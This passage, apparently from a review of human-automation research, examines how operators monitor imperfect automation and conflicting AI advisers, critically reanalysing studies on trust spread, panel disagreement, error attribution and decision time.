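More recent experiments test whether an operator's state of mind can predict the next miss. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) uses *return to manual* to mean taking over a task that the automation has failed to complete. In the study, 204 students managed simulated air traffic for three 30-minute periods. Their main job was to find pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other.

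Half the students had automation that highlighted suspicious pairs of aircraft and left the decision to them, while the other half had automation that moved one of the aircraft itself. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of the 30 dangerous pairs correctly and missed the same six. Students whose automation moved the aircraft caught about as many of the missed pairs as the other students did, but took 12 seconds longer.

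Every three minutes the simulation paused, and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the two ratings before each automation failure with that person's average. The odds of catching the pair the automation missed fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that workload was above the person's average. Someone who normally catches 80% of such pairs would catch about 70% when their workload was one point above average. A one-point rise in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40.

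However, people who reported a higher average workload than others did not catch significantly fewer pairs when the researchers analysed both groups together. The useful information was in how each person's workload changed over time, which a single rating at the end of a shift would not show. If resolving conflicts raises a dispatcher's workload for a few minutes, she may be more likely to miss something else in those minutes. The study did not test this, and it did not assign workload at random, so a difficult stretch of traffic could have caused both the higher ratings and the misses.

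Participants were more likely to catch the automation's failures when they trusted it more than they usually did, which is the opposite of what a simple account of complacency predicts. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may have reflected a better sense of when the automation would fail. In their earlier experiment with 102 students, rising trust slowed responses to failures and workload had no effect, but neither finding replicated. An employer who wanted to use operators' ratings to intervene before a miss would therefore have little basis for choosing which rating to monitor.

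Stopping every three minutes to answer questions may also have kept participants more alert than an operator who is not interrupted. Klein and Feltmate describe an older experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the vigilance decrement.

### When one aid lowers trust in the rest

With several aids, the operator also has to decide how much one aid's mistake should affect their trust in the others. Researchers distinguish *component-specific trust*, where people judge each aid on its own record, from *system-wide trust*, where a failure by one aid changes their trust in all of them.

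In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people followed a moving target, as if flying a drone, while they monitored two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability for the whole system, rather than evaluate each aid separately.

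*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews similar results from drone and transport tasks. When one aid was faulty, people typically trusted the reliable ones less too, though their trust in the faulty aid fell further. They then took longer to respond, checked more and performed worse, even with the reliable aids. Feedback on each aid reduced the spread of distrust but did not stop it. Making four drones differ in colour, shape and size did not stop it either.

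In one exception from the early 1990s, people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems lost trust in the faulty one without losing trust in the others. They ran the plant over several days, while most later studies gave people less than an hour. Many of the later tasks were also harder or more hurried. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people may need time and some freedom in how they use the aids before they judge each one separately.

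In their own experiment, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or through voice assistants. One group heard a single voice for the whole house, and the other heard a different voice for each room. After 12 rounds without errors, the living-room system failed 40% of the time for the next 48 rounds. Trust in that system fell by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale in both groups. Trust in the other rooms' systems stayed at roughly 42 to 45 in the group that heard four voices, but rose from about 46 to 65 in the group that heard one.

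Lopez and colleagues treat that rise as a form of system-wide trust, because one system's failure changed ratings of the others. But it is the reverse of the usual pull-down effect, and it made the ratings more accurate, since the other three systems never failed. Participants may have noticed how good those systems were once they had a bad one for comparison. The usage results are less clear. Both groups used the living-room system less once it began to fail. Use of the other three rose from about 34% to 51% of rounds with one voice and stayed at around 35% with four, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant.

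Similar effects appear with newer algorithms. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research on a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. It also cites a study in which people who saw harmful behavior generalized their distrust more from one AI to AI systems in general than from one human to other humans. If this also holds for ordinary errors, an operator with two AI advisers and a human colleague might lose confidence in both advisers after one of them fails, but still trust the colleague.

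In the gauge and smart-home experiments, each aid had its own gauge or room, so the aids could not contradict one another, and it was clear which had failed. When two advisers disagree about the same case, the operator often can't tell which is wrong, so it is reasonable for her to trust both less. It would be a mistake, though, to trust a working gauge less because another had visibly failed.

### How conflict and agreement could change checking

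A conflict between advisers can alert the operator to check. A display can make the conflict obvious, for example by colouring the two routes red. Otherwise, noticing it is itself a vigilance task, and she may get worse at it as the night goes on.

This alarm does not go off when both advisers make the same mistake. Suppose the dispatcher handles 1,000 calls, each with two possible routes, one of them right. Both advisers are right 90% of the time, and she always finds the right route when she checks a call. The table shows what happens as the advisers share more of their errors.

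| Calls on which both advisers are wrong | Calls with a conflict | Wrong routes if she checks only conflicts | Wrong routes if she also checks one agreement in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 180 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 80 | 40 | 80 | 64 |

With one adviser and random checks on a fifth of all calls, she would send 80 crews by the wrong route. Two independent advisers reduce that to 10, even if she never checks a call on which they agree. If the advisers share most of their errors and she still skips the calls on which they agree, the figure is 80 again. The second adviser then saves her 160 checks but makes the service no more accurate. She has no reason to notice this if the advisers' agreement makes her feel that the service is safer.

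Some evidence suggests that people relax when they see agreement. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, participants followed advice more readily when they could see that two assessments matched. Complacency could strengthen this tendency over a long shift. A dispatcher who sees two matching routes on call after call is in much the same position as someone monitoring the predictable aid in the 1993 experiment, and she has other work competing for her attention.

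Many disagreements between aids are harmless, as when two routes differ by half a minute. Suppose 100 conflicts occur in one shift and only two matter. Checking them all at 45 seconds each takes 75 minutes, and 98 of the checks change nothing. People may stop responding to conflicts because of *habituation*, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, or because they have learned that most conflicts don't matter. Ignoring conflicts because most are harmless is sensible in 98 of these cases but dangerous in the other two. Similarly, people in vigilance experiments detect fewer signals when signals make up a smaller share of what they see. Those who start with frequent signals continue to do better even after signals become rare. A dispatcher whose first weeks include many conflicts that matter might therefore stay alert to them for longer, although these experiments did not involve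 monitoring advisers.

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished acting on an alarm from assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms mainly weaken the first, and missed problems mainly weaken the second. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* used this distinction to study how distrust spreads among eight automated gauges, one of which gave either false alarms or misses. With advisers, a harmless conflict is like a false alarm, and an error they share is like a miss. The operator learns that a conflict was harmless whenever she checks it, but she learns of a shared error only if she checks a case on which the advisers agreed, or if someone tells her later that the crew arrived late. With experience, she could therefore come to take conflicts less seriously without learning to doubt the advisers when they agree.

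More accurate advisers would not necessarily solve the problem. Conflicts would be rarer, so operators would lose less time to false alarms, but they would also have fewer interruptions to a monotonous watch and less practice at resolving conflicts.

This account combines separate lines of research, and none of the experiments varied how often advisers contradicted each other over a long watch. Parasuraman and colleagues used a single aid, and in the studies of system-wide trust each aid had a separate job. Narayanan and Feigh recorded extra checking, but in a short planning task. A direct test could give people two advisers for a two-hour watch. The advisers would disagree on 2% of cases for one group and 20% for the other, and both groups would see the same number of shared errors, where both advisers are wrong in the same way, in each half hour. If conflict keeps people alert, the group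 with frequent conflicts should catch more of the shared errors, by a margin that grows during the watch. If people learn to ignore conflict, that group should check a shrinking share of its conflicts and catch no more of the shared errors than the other group.

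## When AI advisers contradict each other

In their disaster-relief experiment, Narayanan and Feigh recorded people's checking, decision time and workload while two AI agents gave them contradictory information, but they did not test a long period of monitoring. Tsuchiya and Baba showed how people's answers change as a panel of AI advisers goes from unanimity to an almost even split. They did not measure decision time or NASA-TLX workload.

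### Two agents and two maps

Narayanan and Feigh showed participants a city divided into an eight-by-eight grid. In each of 12 rounds, participants placed food and a generator, each covering a two-by-two block. One agent suggested a site for the food, and another suggested a site for the generator. The best site for the food depended partly on where people lived, and the best site for the generator partly on where the power was out. Both also depended on flooding and no-go areas, which participants could see only through the agents' summary maps. Participants could open the population map, the outage map and either agent's summary map before they accepted a suggestion or chose another site. After each round, they saw a score for each resource and a combined score.

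Each agent's summary map was wrong in six of the 12 rounds. In the two groups with conflicting maps, exactly one agent's map was wrong in each round. In the two groups with matching maps, both agents' maps were wrong in the same six rounds.

After five practice rounds, half the participants read the team-model briefing, which explained why the agents' maps might be inconsistent. The others went straight to the main task.

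All the main tests compare people with and without the briefing. The table gives the χ² value from a Kruskal-Wallis test for each comparison. This test ranks all the observations and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are. Values above 3.84 are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Participants without the briefing | Maps matched | Maps conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Made better decisions | 0.04 (no detectable difference) | 9.28 |
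| Opened more information | 31.03 | 8.28 |
| Took longer | 50.25 | 31.86 |
| Accepted fewer suggestions | 15.43 | 6.40 |
| Reported more mental demand | no difference reported | 5.38 |
| Reported more effort | no difference reported | 5.43 |

The briefing on why the maps might differ made the work faster. When the maps conflicted, it also seemed to make the work easier, but people who had been briefed placed the supplies less well than people who had not.

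Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the briefing gave participants an "illusion of understanding" that lowered their early scores and wore off with practice. With conflicting maps, scores rose by about 1.03 points per round (on a scale of 0 to 100) among people with the briefing and 0.57 points among people without it. Only the first trend was statistically significant, but the difference between the two, 0.46 points with a standard error of about 0.57, could easily be chance. It is unknown whether people with the briefing would have caught up in a longer session.

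Narayanan and Feigh also conclude that the briefing increased acceptance of the agents' suggestions without causing over-reliance, because the share of appropriate responses (right suggestions accepted and wrong ones rejected) did not change. With agents that are right half the time, the conclusion doesn't follow, because accepting more suggestions regardless of quality would also leave that share unchanged. Someone who accepts 40% of suggestions regardless of quality accepts 40% of the right ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, so half of her responses are appropriate. If a briefing leads her to accept 70% of suggestions, still regardless of quality, she accepts 70% of the right ones and rejects 30% of the wrong ones, so half of her responses are still appropriate.

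### Did conflict make people more vigilant?

Narayanan and Feigh attribute the better decisions of people without the briefing to "increased vigilance", although the clicks they counted measure verification. They say these participants noticed that the agents' maps were inconsistent and monitored the agents more actively. However, people without the briefing also opened more information and took longer when the maps matched and there was no inconsistency to notice. The difference in clicks was, if anything, clearer in that condition. The missing briefing therefore explains the extra checking better than the conflict does, because people who have not been told how a system works have more to find out.

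Extra checking was associated with better decisions only when the maps conflicted, which the study's design can explain. A correct map was always available in those rounds. When the maps matched, anyone who opened both saw the same map twice, and in half of the rounds it was wrong, so more checking could not reveal the correct one.

Opening both conflicting maps would have let participants hedge by choosing a site that looked good on both, which would score reasonably well whichever map was correct. Someone who opened only one map might have relied on the wrong one. Opening both would not have shown which map was wrong, because participants couldn't see the original flooding data. If people without the briefing hedged more often, they would have clicked more, taken longer and scored higher without working out which agent to believe. Narayanan and Feigh do not report whether this group hedged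 more often.

The same design feature would complicate a direct comparison of conflict with agreement, because people with conflicting maps had better information available than people with matching ones. Higher scores under conflict would therefore not show that conflict had made anyone more careful. In most studies the bias instead lowers scores under conflict, because advisers tend to disagree on cases where their advice is poor.

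One result comes closer to showing an effect of conflict on time. People who did not get the briefing and whose maps matched decided about 1.7 seconds faster with each round, or about 19 seconds faster by the end. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the agents' coordinated behaviour was easy to recognise. If conflict prevents people from learning a routine, those with conflicting maps and no briefing should have stayed slow, but Narayanan and Feigh give no corresponding figure for that group.

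The differences in mental demand and effort are weak evidence of an effect on workload, because their p-values rise from about 0.02 to about 0.12 after a standard correction for testing all six NASA-TLX scales. At most, the results show that knowing why the agents differed made the conflict less demanding. They don't show that conflict itself increased workload, because both groups in the comparison had conflicting maps.

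### Why 480 decisions are not 480 people

Some of the χ² values in the table are too large to have come from 40 people, which is the number in each comparison. The Kruskal-Wallis statistic can be written as

χ² = (N − 1) × (variation in ranks between the groups) / (total variation in ranks)

where N is the number of observations. The variation between groups cannot exceed the total, so the statistic cannot exceed N − 1. With one observation per person, the limit is 39, and the reported value for decision time with matching maps is 50.25.

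The practical limit is even lower. If every person in one group of 20 were slower than every person in the other, and no two people had the same time, the statistic would be 29.3. The values for time with conflicting maps (31.86) and clicks with matching maps (31.03) also exceed this. Narayanan and Feigh must therefore have analysed individual decisions, 12 from each person, for decision time, and almost certainly did the same for clicks. That gives 480 observations in each comparison, which makes the reported values possible.

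The test wrongly treats all 480 observations as independent, even though they come from 40 people who each made 12 decisions. A person's decisions vary, but someone who reads slowly or likes to open every map will tend to do so round after round. If a few such people happen to land in the same group, the test counts each person's habits 12 times and makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

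Statisticians estimate the size of this problem with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people. With 12 decisions per person and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 4.3, so the 480 decisions carry about as much information as 112 independent ones. Dividing a χ² value by the design effect gives a rough correction.

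By this method, the difference in decision time with matching maps would remain significant even if each person's 12 times were identical. The difference in time with conflicting maps and the difference in clicks with matching maps remain significant if ρ is below about 0.65. The difference in clicks with conflicting maps is no longer significant once ρ exceeds about 0.11, and ρ is probably higher than that because people's clicking habits differ. The evidence that people without the briefing checked more when the agents' maps conflicted is therefore much weaker than its reported significance (p < 0.01) suggests, although the evidence that they took longer is fairly strong.

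Decision quality is harder to assess because Narayanan and Feigh don't say whether its χ² value of 9.28 came from 40 people or 480 decisions. If they analysed individual decisions, the result stays significant only if ρ is below about 0.13. A value that low is possible, because success may depend more on the round than on the person. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, accuracy varied a great deal between listings and hardly at all between people.

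Mishra and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing their 3,840 judgements with a model that included a separate baseline for each person and each listing. When they repeated the comparisons between groups using a single accuracy score for each of the 240 participants, they got similar estimates. The same check on Narayanan and Feigh's data would settle most of these doubts.

### Unanimity, one dissenter and an even split

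The AI advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of branching questions about the case. A language model turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Before receiving any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average.

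Of the 348 participants, 260 saw plain advisers and 88 saw a panel of three with faces, names and a conversational tone. These features had no detectable effect on accuracy or reliance.

People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on two tasks. On the income task, they were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one adviser. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. The number of advisers had no significant effect on the recidivism task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

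How the panel split had a much larger effect on people's answers. The table covers the five-adviser panels. "Switched" is the share of cases in which participants adopted the majority's answer after first giving a different one. "Kept" is the share in which they stuck with a correct first answer when the majority was wrong.

| | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
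| Switched: income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Switched: recidivism | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Switched: dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| Kept: income | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Kept: recidivism | 58% | 50% | 84% |
| Kept: dating | 44% | 62% | 67% |

A single dissenter made people significantly less likely to switch their answers on the recidivism and dating tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba interpret this as a release from pressure to conform. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people heard everyone else in a group give the same wrong answer to an easy visual question, and they went along with it 37% of the time. Later research found that a group can have much less influence when it isn't unanimous.

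Psychologists distinguish *normative conformity*, going along with a group to be accepted or to avoid friction, from *informational conformity*, going along because the others are probably right. Tsuchiya and Baba found little sign of normative conformity. Participants' average ratings of whether the AI had pressured them or seemed pushy were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people with five advisers did not feel significantly more pressure than people with one. People who felt more pressure also switched more in one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, recidivism with five advisers, but one link in nine tests is not strong evidence.

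Informational conformity is more plausible, but it is hard to distinguish from good judgement. When five reasonably accurate advisers all contradict someone who is right 64% of the time, she should usually change her mind. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, treat the size of the majority as evidence in this way. If each adviser is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its margin:

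odds that the majority is right = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(votes for − votes against)

Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were each right on 70% of cases. If their errors were independent, a unanimous panel of five would be right 98.6% of the time and a four-to-one majority 92.7%. A three-to-two majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser, because its margin is one vote. The real models surely shared some errors, so the larger margins would have been less reliable than these figures, but the ranking should be similar. A person who ignored social pressure and only weighed the evidence would also switch most often after unanimity and least often after an even split.

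By that standard, participants were too reluctant to switch when a single adviser dissented. On the recidivism task, when their first answer was wrong and the majority was right, they switched to the correct answer in 68% of cases if the panel was unanimous but only 35% if one adviser dissented. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the general reluctance to switch on this task to its high stakes.

The benefit of showing dissent is less certain. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because dissent encourages people to reconsider. With five advisers, however, a lone dissenter did not make people significantly more likely to keep a correct first answer on any task. The only significant difference in how often people kept their answer was between unanimity and an even split on the income task.

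These rows rest on very few cases, because a large majority is rarely wrong. The dating figure for unanimous panels averages 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.53. Shares between 0 and 1 can vary that much only in a tiny sample, and together the two numbers imply that at most nine of the 32 participants ever faced a unanimous wrong panel after giving a correct answer. This is little evidence on the danger of a confident, mistaken consensus, which is a central concern in this research.

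The three-adviser panels provide firmer evidence. On all three tasks, people kept a correct first answer against a wrong majority significantly more often when the panel split two to one than when it was unanimous. On the income task, the share rose from 21% to 60%. But people also adopted correct advice less often after a split, and on the income task that share fell from 90% to 46%. When people had first disagreed with the majority, their final answers were right 53% to 57% of the time after unanimity and 47% to 51% after a split. People relied less on a split majority whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if disagreement mainly makes them doubt the advice in general. Because the splits arose naturally, differences between the cases may also have contributed to these results.

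Agreement was also persuasive in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, second opinions reduced over-reliance except when people believed the opinions came from another AI that mostly agreed with the first.

### Whether an even split confuses people

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of a significant accuracy gain after three-to-two splits to confusion. A simpler possible explanation is that a three-to-two majority is right at most 70% of the time, which is little better than the 64% people achieve without advice. Sasahara and colleagues point out that people can be well calibrated when they trust a majority less after a narrow split. In one of their examples, with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of all cases but in only 84.5% of those with an eight-to-six split.

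This explanation is incomplete, because a two-to-one majority also has a margin of one vote and so should in theory be worth exactly as much as a three-to-two majority. Yet when three advisers split two to one, accuracy improved after the advice on all three tasks. Something other than the margin must account for the difference. For example, the two extra opinions may have confused people.

How often the majority of a split panel is right also depends on the difficulty of the cases. Suppose that 90% of the available models are right on half of the cases, and only 50% are right on the other half. A panel of three drawn from these models will split two to one on 27% of the easier cases and 75% of the harder ones. A panel of five will split three to two on 8% of the easier cases and 63% of the harder ones. Three-to-two splits are therefore more concentrated among the harder cases, where the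 models do no better than chance. In this example, the majority is right on 61% of the two-to-one splits but only 55% of the three-to-two splits. Following it would not help someone whose unaided accuracy is 64%.

At the end of the session, participants rated how much the AI support had confused them. Average ratings were low, between 1.8 and 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and did not differ significantly between panels of one, three and five advisers. On the income task they were almost identical (2.40 with one adviser and 2.43 with five). This suggests that close splits were not seriously confusing, although a single rating for all 50 cases could hide a few confusing ones.

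Some participants wrote that disagreement had confused them. One of those quoted, who worked on the dating task, had seen a panel of three advisers. With panels of that size, people's accuracy improved even when the advisers disagreed, so people can apparently feel confused without deciding badly.

A three-to-two split most clearly affected participants' confidence, which they rated from 0 to 6 before and after the advice. On the income task, confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17 after this split but rose from 4.16 to 4.59 after unanimous advice. Confidence also fell significantly after a three-to-two split on the recidivism task. It did not change significantly on any task after a four-to-one split.

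The loss of confidence that Tsuchiya and Baba list among the drawbacks of disagreement may have been useful. If the cases that divided the panel were harder, participants were right to feel less sure of them. An unsure operator could ask for more information or pass the case to someone else. The experiment offered neither option, so it could not show whether acting on doubt in these ways would have helped.

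The study also does not show whether resolving an even split takes more effort. Two of the questions at the end were whether the AI had reduced the burden of deciding and whether it could help people complete tasks with less effort. For both, the average answer did not differ significantly with panel size. Sasahara and colleagues use the term *reconciliation load* for the mental effort of reconciling conflicting advice. They hypothesize that this load does not fall as the dissenting share grows, but they do not test it.

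By their calculations, if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. An operator who stopped to resolve every visible disagreement would therefore stop in most cases and almost never change the answer.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

Conflict also affects what operators learn. When a decision turns out badly, the operator has to work out which adviser was at fault and may blame the wrong one.

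Narayanan and Feigh report a possible example. Among people with conflicting maps, those without the briefing felt that the food agent caused trouble more often, although the two agents were equally accurate. Narayanan and Feigh conclude that the briefing gave people a fairer view of the agents' relative competence. The finding is fragile, because participants rated both agents on seven qualities under two map conditions, and this was the only significant difference among the 28 possible comparisons. One or two would be expected to reach significance by chance.

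Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied conflicting AI advice in a naval battle game. Each of the 26 players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another recommended how many should attack. Each AI saw only its own region, and both drew on the same five aircraft, so following one could leave too few for the other. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and had 30 seconds for each. They could see the score but not which decisions had helped or hurt it.

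The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they waited and then sent aircraft a few at a time, but the defence AI recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad result, players who had attacked early often attacked late in the next game and left their defence much as it was. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players misplaced the blame because they saw the outcome only after a chain of decisions.

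The main analysis makes this pattern look stronger than it is, because it includes only pairs of games in which the player kept the same overall defensive strategy. That left the timing of the attack as the main thing that could change. A second analysis, which also included some changes of defence, gave a similar result. But other results in the study show that players who had followed the defence AI's approach were among the most likely to change strategy after a bad game. Many of them evidently reconsidered their defence, even if they did not find a better one.

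Players may also have been reacting to the next game instead of the last one. Bad results were most common in the hardest games, and the fixed order of difficulty put an easier game after each hard one, except at the end of the session. Players could see the enemy's strength on screen, and facing fewer enemy aircraft gave them good reason to change the timing of an attack, whichever adviser they blamed for the previous loss.

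Delaying the attack may not have been a judgement on the attack adviser. Parakh and Feigh note that players may have seen the loss as a sign of weak defence and held aircraft back in reserve. If so, they were right that the defence was weak, but holding aircraft back was a poor way to fix it.

The study has the same statistical weakness as the disaster-relief experiment. Its tests treat the transitions between games as independent, although each player contributed up to five of them. Parakh and Feigh also infer blame entirely from how people played. After every game, players rated their trust in each AI and described any suggestion that might have made them lose. These answers are much more direct evidence of whom players blamed, but Parakh and Feigh did not analyse them.

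## Why conflicting advice can slow a decision

Parakh and Feigh's players had 30 seconds for every move, regardless of how compatible the two AIs' recommendations were. Operators who set their own pace can respond to a conflict by taking longer. But a second adviser takes time to read even when it agrees with the first, so conflict isn't necessarily the reason a decision with two advisers is slow.

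### The parts of decision time

Once the operator has looked at the case, the remaining decision time has four parts: reading the advice, noticing a conflict, checking the evidence and committing to an answer. The ambulance dispatcher's times in the opening example might divide up like this:

| | Routes agree | Routes conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reading both recommendations | 4 s | 4 s |
| Comparing them and noticing any conflict | 1 s | 2 s |
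| Checking the evidence | 2 s | 32 s |
| Committing to a route | 3 s | 7 s |
| Total | 10 s | 45 s |

The conflict added 35 seconds, and she spent 30 of them on checking. The reading took four seconds either way.

Extra reading can sometimes speed up a decision. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. For half of the session, the display also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle. Correct decisions took about 10.7 seconds on average with this information and 11.7 without it, probably because it saved the students some of the working-out.

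### Second opinions on film reviews

In the first of their three experiments, Lu and colleagues randomly assigned 428 people to four groups. Everyone judged the same 20 film reviews with the same AI's verdict on screen. One group got no other advice, while the other three also saw a one-line verdict from a human peer on every review. The peers contradicted the AI on 23%, 49% or 70% of reviews, depending on the group.

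Participants in the groups with 49% and 70% conflict took significantly longer per review than those with no second opinion, but the group with 23% conflict did not. The delays were small, at 0.17 standard deviations for the 49% group and 0.15 for the 70% group. People averaged about five to eight seconds per review across the three experiments, so if the standard deviation was six seconds, for example, the delay was about one second.

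That last result helps to separate the effect of conflict from the effect of reading an extra verdict. People in the 23% group had an extra verdict to read on every review, like the other two groups, yet it added little or no time. The groups with more conflict were significantly slower than the 23% group, by about 0.1 standard deviations. But the delay was no longer at 70% conflict than at 49%, although it should have been about 1.4 times as long if every contradiction added the same amount of time. People who see a peer contradict the AI on most reviews may stop treating each contradiction as a reason to look again.

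The extra time did not make people more accurate. In the group with 23% conflict, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. The AI was right on three quarters of the reviews, so the first change raised accuracy by 3 points (0.25 × 12) and the second lowered it by about 4.6 (0.75 × 6.1). The net loss of 1.6 points was not statistically significant. With the same two changes, accuracy would have stayed the same if the AI had been right on about 66% of reviews, and would have risen if the AI had been right less often.

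Lu and colleagues also examined how people responded to agreement and disagreement on individual reviews. The table shows the chance that a typical participant followed the AI on a typical review, calculated from the results of their statistical model. Each range covers the three kinds of peer.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Peer agreed with the AI | 83–84% | 64–71% |
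| Peer disagreed with the AI | 67–73% | 49–59% |

A contradiction made people less willing to follow the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. The drop was somewhat larger when the AI was wrong, so people could sometimes tell which side to believe, but not often enough to make up for the good advice they rejected. People also followed wrong advice less often when the peer agreed with it. Contradictions on some reviews may have made people doubt the AI on others.

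People in the group with the most conflict were more confident in their correct decisions than people with no second opinion, and the two groups' confidence in wrong decisions did not differ significantly. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, by contrast, lost confidence on some tasks when a panel of five split three to two, but they had already committed to a first answer.

The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether it matters who gives the second opinion. The second opinions were the same peers' verdicts, but half of the participants who saw them believed they came from another AI. The label made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and over-reliance fell in three of them. Accuracy fell significantly in two groups, one whose supposed second AI mostly agreed with the first AI and one whose human peers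 mostly disagreed with it. Always showing a second opinion therefore did not improve accuracy, and sometimes reduced it.

### How much the recorded times can show

Participants in the first experiment only skimmed the reviews (the median session lasted under three minutes), so they did not use the extra second after a contradiction for careful verification. They may have glanced at the text again or hesitated over the button. Lu and colleagues compare this behaviour to that of people who label data for a living, and note that decision-makers with more at stake would probably take longer and think more analytically.

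Lu and colleagues also compared average times only between groups, not between agreeing and disagreeing reviews within a group, so their comparison can't show whether each conflict causes a delay. For example, if people without a second opinion averaged six seconds and people who saw conflict on half of their reviews averaged seven, the second group might be taking eight seconds on the conflicts and six on the rest. They might instead be taking seven seconds on every review because the peer has made them generally wary. The group averages would be the same in both cases.

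The tests of decision time also treat each person's 20 decisions as independent, the same weakness as in the disaster-relief experiment. By the design-effect formula, the overall difference in time between the four groups stays significant only if less than about 19% of the variation comes from stable differences between people. For the groups with 23% and 49% conflict, the comparison that best separates the effect of conflict from that of reading, the limit is about 10%. Some people skim much faster than others, so the true figure could easily be higher. The effect on over-reliance is much less vulnerable to this problem, because each person saw only five wrong recommendations and the difference between groups would remain significant even if each person had responded to all five in the same way.

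### Why optional advice cost no time

In the third experiment, 336 people either had no second opinion or could press a button to request one from a peer. Having the button did not increase decision time.

Most participants never requested a second opinion. Only 34% of those whose peers usually agreed with the AI, and 39% of those whose peers usually disagreed, requested even one, and those who did asked on fewer than half of the reviews. Across all participants, a second opinion appeared on about 16% of decisions in the first group and 15% in the second. If peers contradicted the AI about as often as before, participants would have seen a conflict on roughly 4% and 11% of decisions, compared with 23% and 70% when the second opinion was always on screen. Even if each conflict added a full second, the group averages would rise by only about 0.04 and 0.11 seconds, which an experiment of this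 size could not detect. The lack of a measured delay therefore does not show that people resolve conflicts faster when they have asked for the advice.

People who asked for a second opinion from a peer who usually agreed with the AI may have used the AI's advice better. Lu and colleagues matched 31 such people with similar people who had no option to ask. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches. Accuracy was 73% and 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and these figures imply that under-reliance was about 20% in both groups. People asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, which would help explain the pattern. But the sample was small, and because these people had chosen to ask, they may have differed from their matches in ways that the matching missed. Among the 44 people who asked peers who usually disagreed with the AI, under-reliance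 rose as before. Similarly, Kokje and colleagues found that showing the AI's advice late and selectively in a face-matching task reduced over-reliance but also led people to disregard more correct advice.

### Weak evidence and caution

Psychologists explain the timing of quick choices with *evidence accumulation models*. In the simplest version, the operator keeps a running total of evidence for one option over another. The total starts at zero, rises with evidence for the first option and falls with evidence for the second. She chooses when it reaches an upper limit, +*a*, or a lower limit, −*a*. The average speed at which the total moves towards the correct limit is the *drift*, *v*, and random noise, *s*, makes it wander on the way. The limit represents caution: a higher *a* means that she wants more evidence before she commits herself. Then

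mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²)

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*/*s*²))

The table gives example values with *s* = 1. Times are in arbitrary units and exclude reading and pressing a key.

| | Drift *v* | Limit *a* | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Clear evidence, more caution | 1 | 1.5 | 1.36 | 95% |
| Weak evidence | 0.25 | 1 | 0.98 | 62% |
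| Weak evidence, more caution | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.15 | 68% |

Conflicting advice can slow a decision in both of these ways. Two contradictory recommendations largely cancel out, which leaves the operator with weaker evidence, and the contradiction may also make her more cautious. In this example, weaker evidence alone lengthens the decision by less than a third. If she also becomes more cautious, the decision takes nearly three times as long as with clear evidence, and the added caution raises accuracy only from 62% to 68%. She would need a limit of 4 to regain 88% accuracy on weak evidence, and her mean decision time would then be 12.2, sixteen times the original.

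Mulling over the same two recommendations is therefore a slow way to resolve a conflict. Opening the bridge camera gives the dispatcher new evidence, which increases the drift in the model.

### How advice enters the decision

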